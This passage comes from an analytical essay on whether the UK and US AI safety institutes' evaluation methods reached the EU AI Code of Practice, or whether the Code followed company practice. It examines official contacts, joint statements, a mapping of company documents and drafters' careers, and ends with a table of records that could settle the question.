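In a field this small, it isn't surprising that one of the people leading Working Group 2 had worked at an institute. Hogarth reported that the UK institute had recruited 23 technical researchers by February 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people in the world had suitable experience, including those 23, and that the Commission picked the group's three leaders from the 100 at random. The chance that at least one came from the institute would be

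1 − (77/100 × 76/99 × 75/98) ≈ 55%.

With 300 suitable people, the chance would be about 21%. The Commission did not choose at random, and nobody knows how large the pool was. But unless the pool was very large, the Commission could easily have appointed someone like Zacherl even if it had no interest in the institute's methods.

### Official contacts

EU and US leaders met in Leuven in April 2024, before the drafting began, for the sixth meeting of their Trade and Technology Council. They said that the AI Office and the US institute would work together on tools to evaluate AI models, Science|Business reported. This cooperation could have brought the US institute's methods to the AI Office.

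The two bodies held their first technical dialogue on 11 July and mostly discussed topics other than evaluation. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists three: watermarking and other ways to authenticate AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for the good of society, specifically weather modelling. The directors also discussed best practices and key risks, so testing may have come up. But if they had exchanged evaluation methods in any detail, NIST would probably have mentioned it, given what the leaders had promised in April.

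The AI Office worked more closely with the institutes in the International Network. At the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, members were to see a prototype of a joint test and endorse a statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. The AI Office had coordinated the statement with the UK, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024).

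The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) is the clearest documented case of EU and UK officials working together on a text about risk assessment while the chairs were drafting the Code. The Network wrote that a good risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. For reproducibility, it wanted independent evaluators to be able to replicate an assessment. The Code's second draft followed a month later and was the first to define reproducibility.

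The match is weak, though. The statement mentions neither kind of validity and does not discuss portability, so the RAND paper remains a much closer source for the second draft's criteria. The other qualities in the statement are too general to identify a source. And because the AI Office coordinated the work, any shared idea could have passed from Brussels to London.

The AI Office had little chance to learn from joint tests before the drafters had settled most of the rules. Experts from the UK, the US and Singapore ran the prototype test presented in San Francisco. The Commission took part in the Network's third exercise, on AI agents, but that took place in mid-2025, when the Code was nearly finished.

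A brief from March 2025, the month of the third draft, suggests that the UK institute and the AI Office had little formal cooperation. In *Looking Ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recommend that the two bodies work together on standards and coordinate their evaluations to avoid duplication and make results comparable. For instance, the bodies could agree on who evaluates which systems, meet regularly to interpret results, or recognise each other's findings. Thurnherr and colleagues propose a memorandum of understanding as a first step. The UK institute already had such agreements with its counterparts in the US and Singapore.

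They also report that the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. They suggest that the two bodies should jointly fund researchers to rotate between their offices. In the documented staff moves, Zacherl and Rajkumar went from the UK government to the group of independent drafters, not to the AI Office.

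Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the brief, was a vice-chair of Working Group 2 at the time. According to a footnote, work on the brief began before her involvement in the Code and was entirely unrelated to it. Still, she was well placed to know whether the UK institute and the AI Office had a working arrangement on evaluations. She and her co-authors would hardly have proposed a memorandum as a starting point if such an arrangement had existed.

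Judging by the brief, the institute's methods are therefore unlikely to have reached the Code through an established official programme, but informal advice remains possible. The independent chairs wrote the drafts, and they could read the institute's publications or call a former colleague without an agreement between governments. Thurnherr and colleagues also list sharing evaluation tools as an idea, but anyone could already download Inspect, so a listed idea may already have been happening in practice.

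Relations with the US institute became more difficult in the final months. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and gave it the task of representing American interests abroad. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) points out that its explicit mission now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The institute might still have commented on the Code, but more likely to narrow the rules than to add to them. The change came five months after the revised US misuse guidelines and five weeks before the final text, so we can infer very little from it about what the drafters might have borrowed from the institute earlier.

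### The case for company practice

AI companies had better access to the drafters than the institutes did, at least officially. The companies had their own workshops, while other participants could mostly speak only in plenary sessions, which had time for very few of them. The chairs were also free to meet separately with anyone who asked, so an institute could have had such a meeting too.

The companies had another advantage because only they could sign the Code, and it would have been of little use if none of them had. The chairs did not need a consensus, so they could adopt rules that most participants disliked. But within about three weeks of the Code's publication, major companies had signed it and the Commission and the AI Board had approved it. So many signatures would have been hard to get that quickly if the companies had found the rules unworkable. A practice that companies already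 followed was therefore more likely to remain in the final text in July, regardless of who had first suggested it.

Soder and Prović also write that the Code's Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a company sets out how it will manage severe risks, "mirrors" policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. They say the Code adds detail, for example by requiring companies to define risk thresholds in advance.

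The G7's code of conduct, the UK government's list of safety practices, NIST's risk management framework and the companies' Seoul commitments all recommend similar things, including model evaluations and outside scrutiny. Soder and Prović think the Code builds directly on this consensus and differs mainly in how it puts the ideas into practice. It specifies which risks companies must test for, when they must test and how they must document it. Their account fits well with the idea that the two sets of methods developed in parallel, although the consensus includes British and American government texts.

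Stelling and colleagues (2025) tested the case for company practice more systematically in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. For each measure in the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments, they looked for relevant passages in more than a dozen companies' public documents, such as safety policies and model cards (the reports companies publish about new models). They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures.

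This is good evidence that the Code's topics were not new to the industry. Drafters could have found precedents for most of their measures in company documents without knowing about the institutes. But Stelling and colleagues were looking for precedents, not origins, and a company's passage can be much weaker than the measure it matches. For example, a company may mention outside testers without promising them four weeks with the model. Some of the documents may also be newer than the measures they match. Google's February 2025 safety policy, for instance, came too late to be a source for the first two drafts.

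The mapping also covers only companies, so it can't show whether a company or an institute came closer to a particular clause of the Code. For the comparison with a misuse actor's abilities, for example, the US institute's wording and Anthropic's are about equally close. Comparing the Code with the institutes' publications alone has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the companies.

Company practice is also not fully independent of governments. The UK co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments, and both institutes had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2024. Staff at those companies could have put lessons from the tests into their policies, and the drafters could then have taken them from there. This indirect influence is possible for policies written in late 2024, but not for Anthropic's first policy, which is older than both institutes.

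### Why a former employee fits both explanations

It is hard to tell from the drafters' careers where a clause came from. One example is the clause in Appendix 3.4 on checking for software bugs and refusals, which resembles METR's earlier advice. Suppose Zacherl proposed it because he had seen such problems while building tests at the UK institute. This would be transfer if his team had worked out the method itself, but parallel development if the team had learned it from METR, with which the institute was in contact. He could also have learned it at DeepMind, in which case the clause would come from company practice.

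The wording and the name of the person who proposed it would be the same in each case. Zacherl's career shows that he could have brought the institute's methods to the Code, but not that he did. To settle that, someone would have to find out where he learned the methods he brought and who used them first.

Several kinds of records could help:

| Record | What would point to transfer | What would point to parallel development |
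|---|---|---|
| Consultation responses and comments on drafts | An institute suggests wording that first appears in the next draft | Companies or researchers suggest it |
| Minutes of workshops with companies | The chairs present an institute's method and ask for reactions | Companies describe the method as their own practice |
| Drafters' notes and messages | A note beside the clause refers to an institute's document | The note refers to METR, a company or an academic paper |
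| The institutes' internal test instructions | The method appears there before anyone else uses it | The instructions credit an outside source |
| Drafters' testimony | A drafter remembers learning it from the institute's own work | A drafter remembers learning it elsewhere |

The first kind would probably be the most useful, because comments have dates and authors. Soder and Prović report that "international and EU governments" were among those who contributed through workshops and written feedback. They do not name the governments, but the AI Office's files may well contain comments from the UK or the US.

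The workshop minutes, which the European Commission promised to all plenary participants, would help most in testing whether the rules came from company practice. If they showed that a company asked for the comparison with "realistic" attackers at the provider workshop before the second draft, the US guidelines would be a less likely source. The minutes would not record a private conversation between a drafter and an institute.

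The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code all signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, unless the AI Office gives written permission. They have explained parts of the finished text in two sets of frequently asked questions and an explainer on Zacherl's website *Code of Practice* (2025). These answer questions that many stakeholders had raised about the Code, but they aren't an account of where each clause came from.

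The AI Office could reduce this secrecy. In August 2025, Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* urged it to work with the drafters on a public report about how they designed the Code, including which meetings should be open and how drafters should deal with lobbying by powerful companies. Some civil society groups had accused the AI Office and the drafters of giving American technology companies privileged access, which gives the AI Office a reason to publish who asked for what. A list of the changes made at the request of companies, researchers and foreign governments would help identify the institutes' influence more than further comparison of the texts.

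Testimony in 2030 would be less reliable, because a drafter would be trying to remember where a phrase came from more than five years earlier. People who have worked on the same problem in several jobs may also never have known exactly where they first heard an idea. The UK institute's own test instructions from before September 2024 could be better evidence, at least for anything Zacherl might have brought with him. If those instructions contained a distinctive method that METR and the companies had not yet used, and the same method then appeared in the first or second draft, transfer from the institute to the code would be much more likely than it looks from the published documents.
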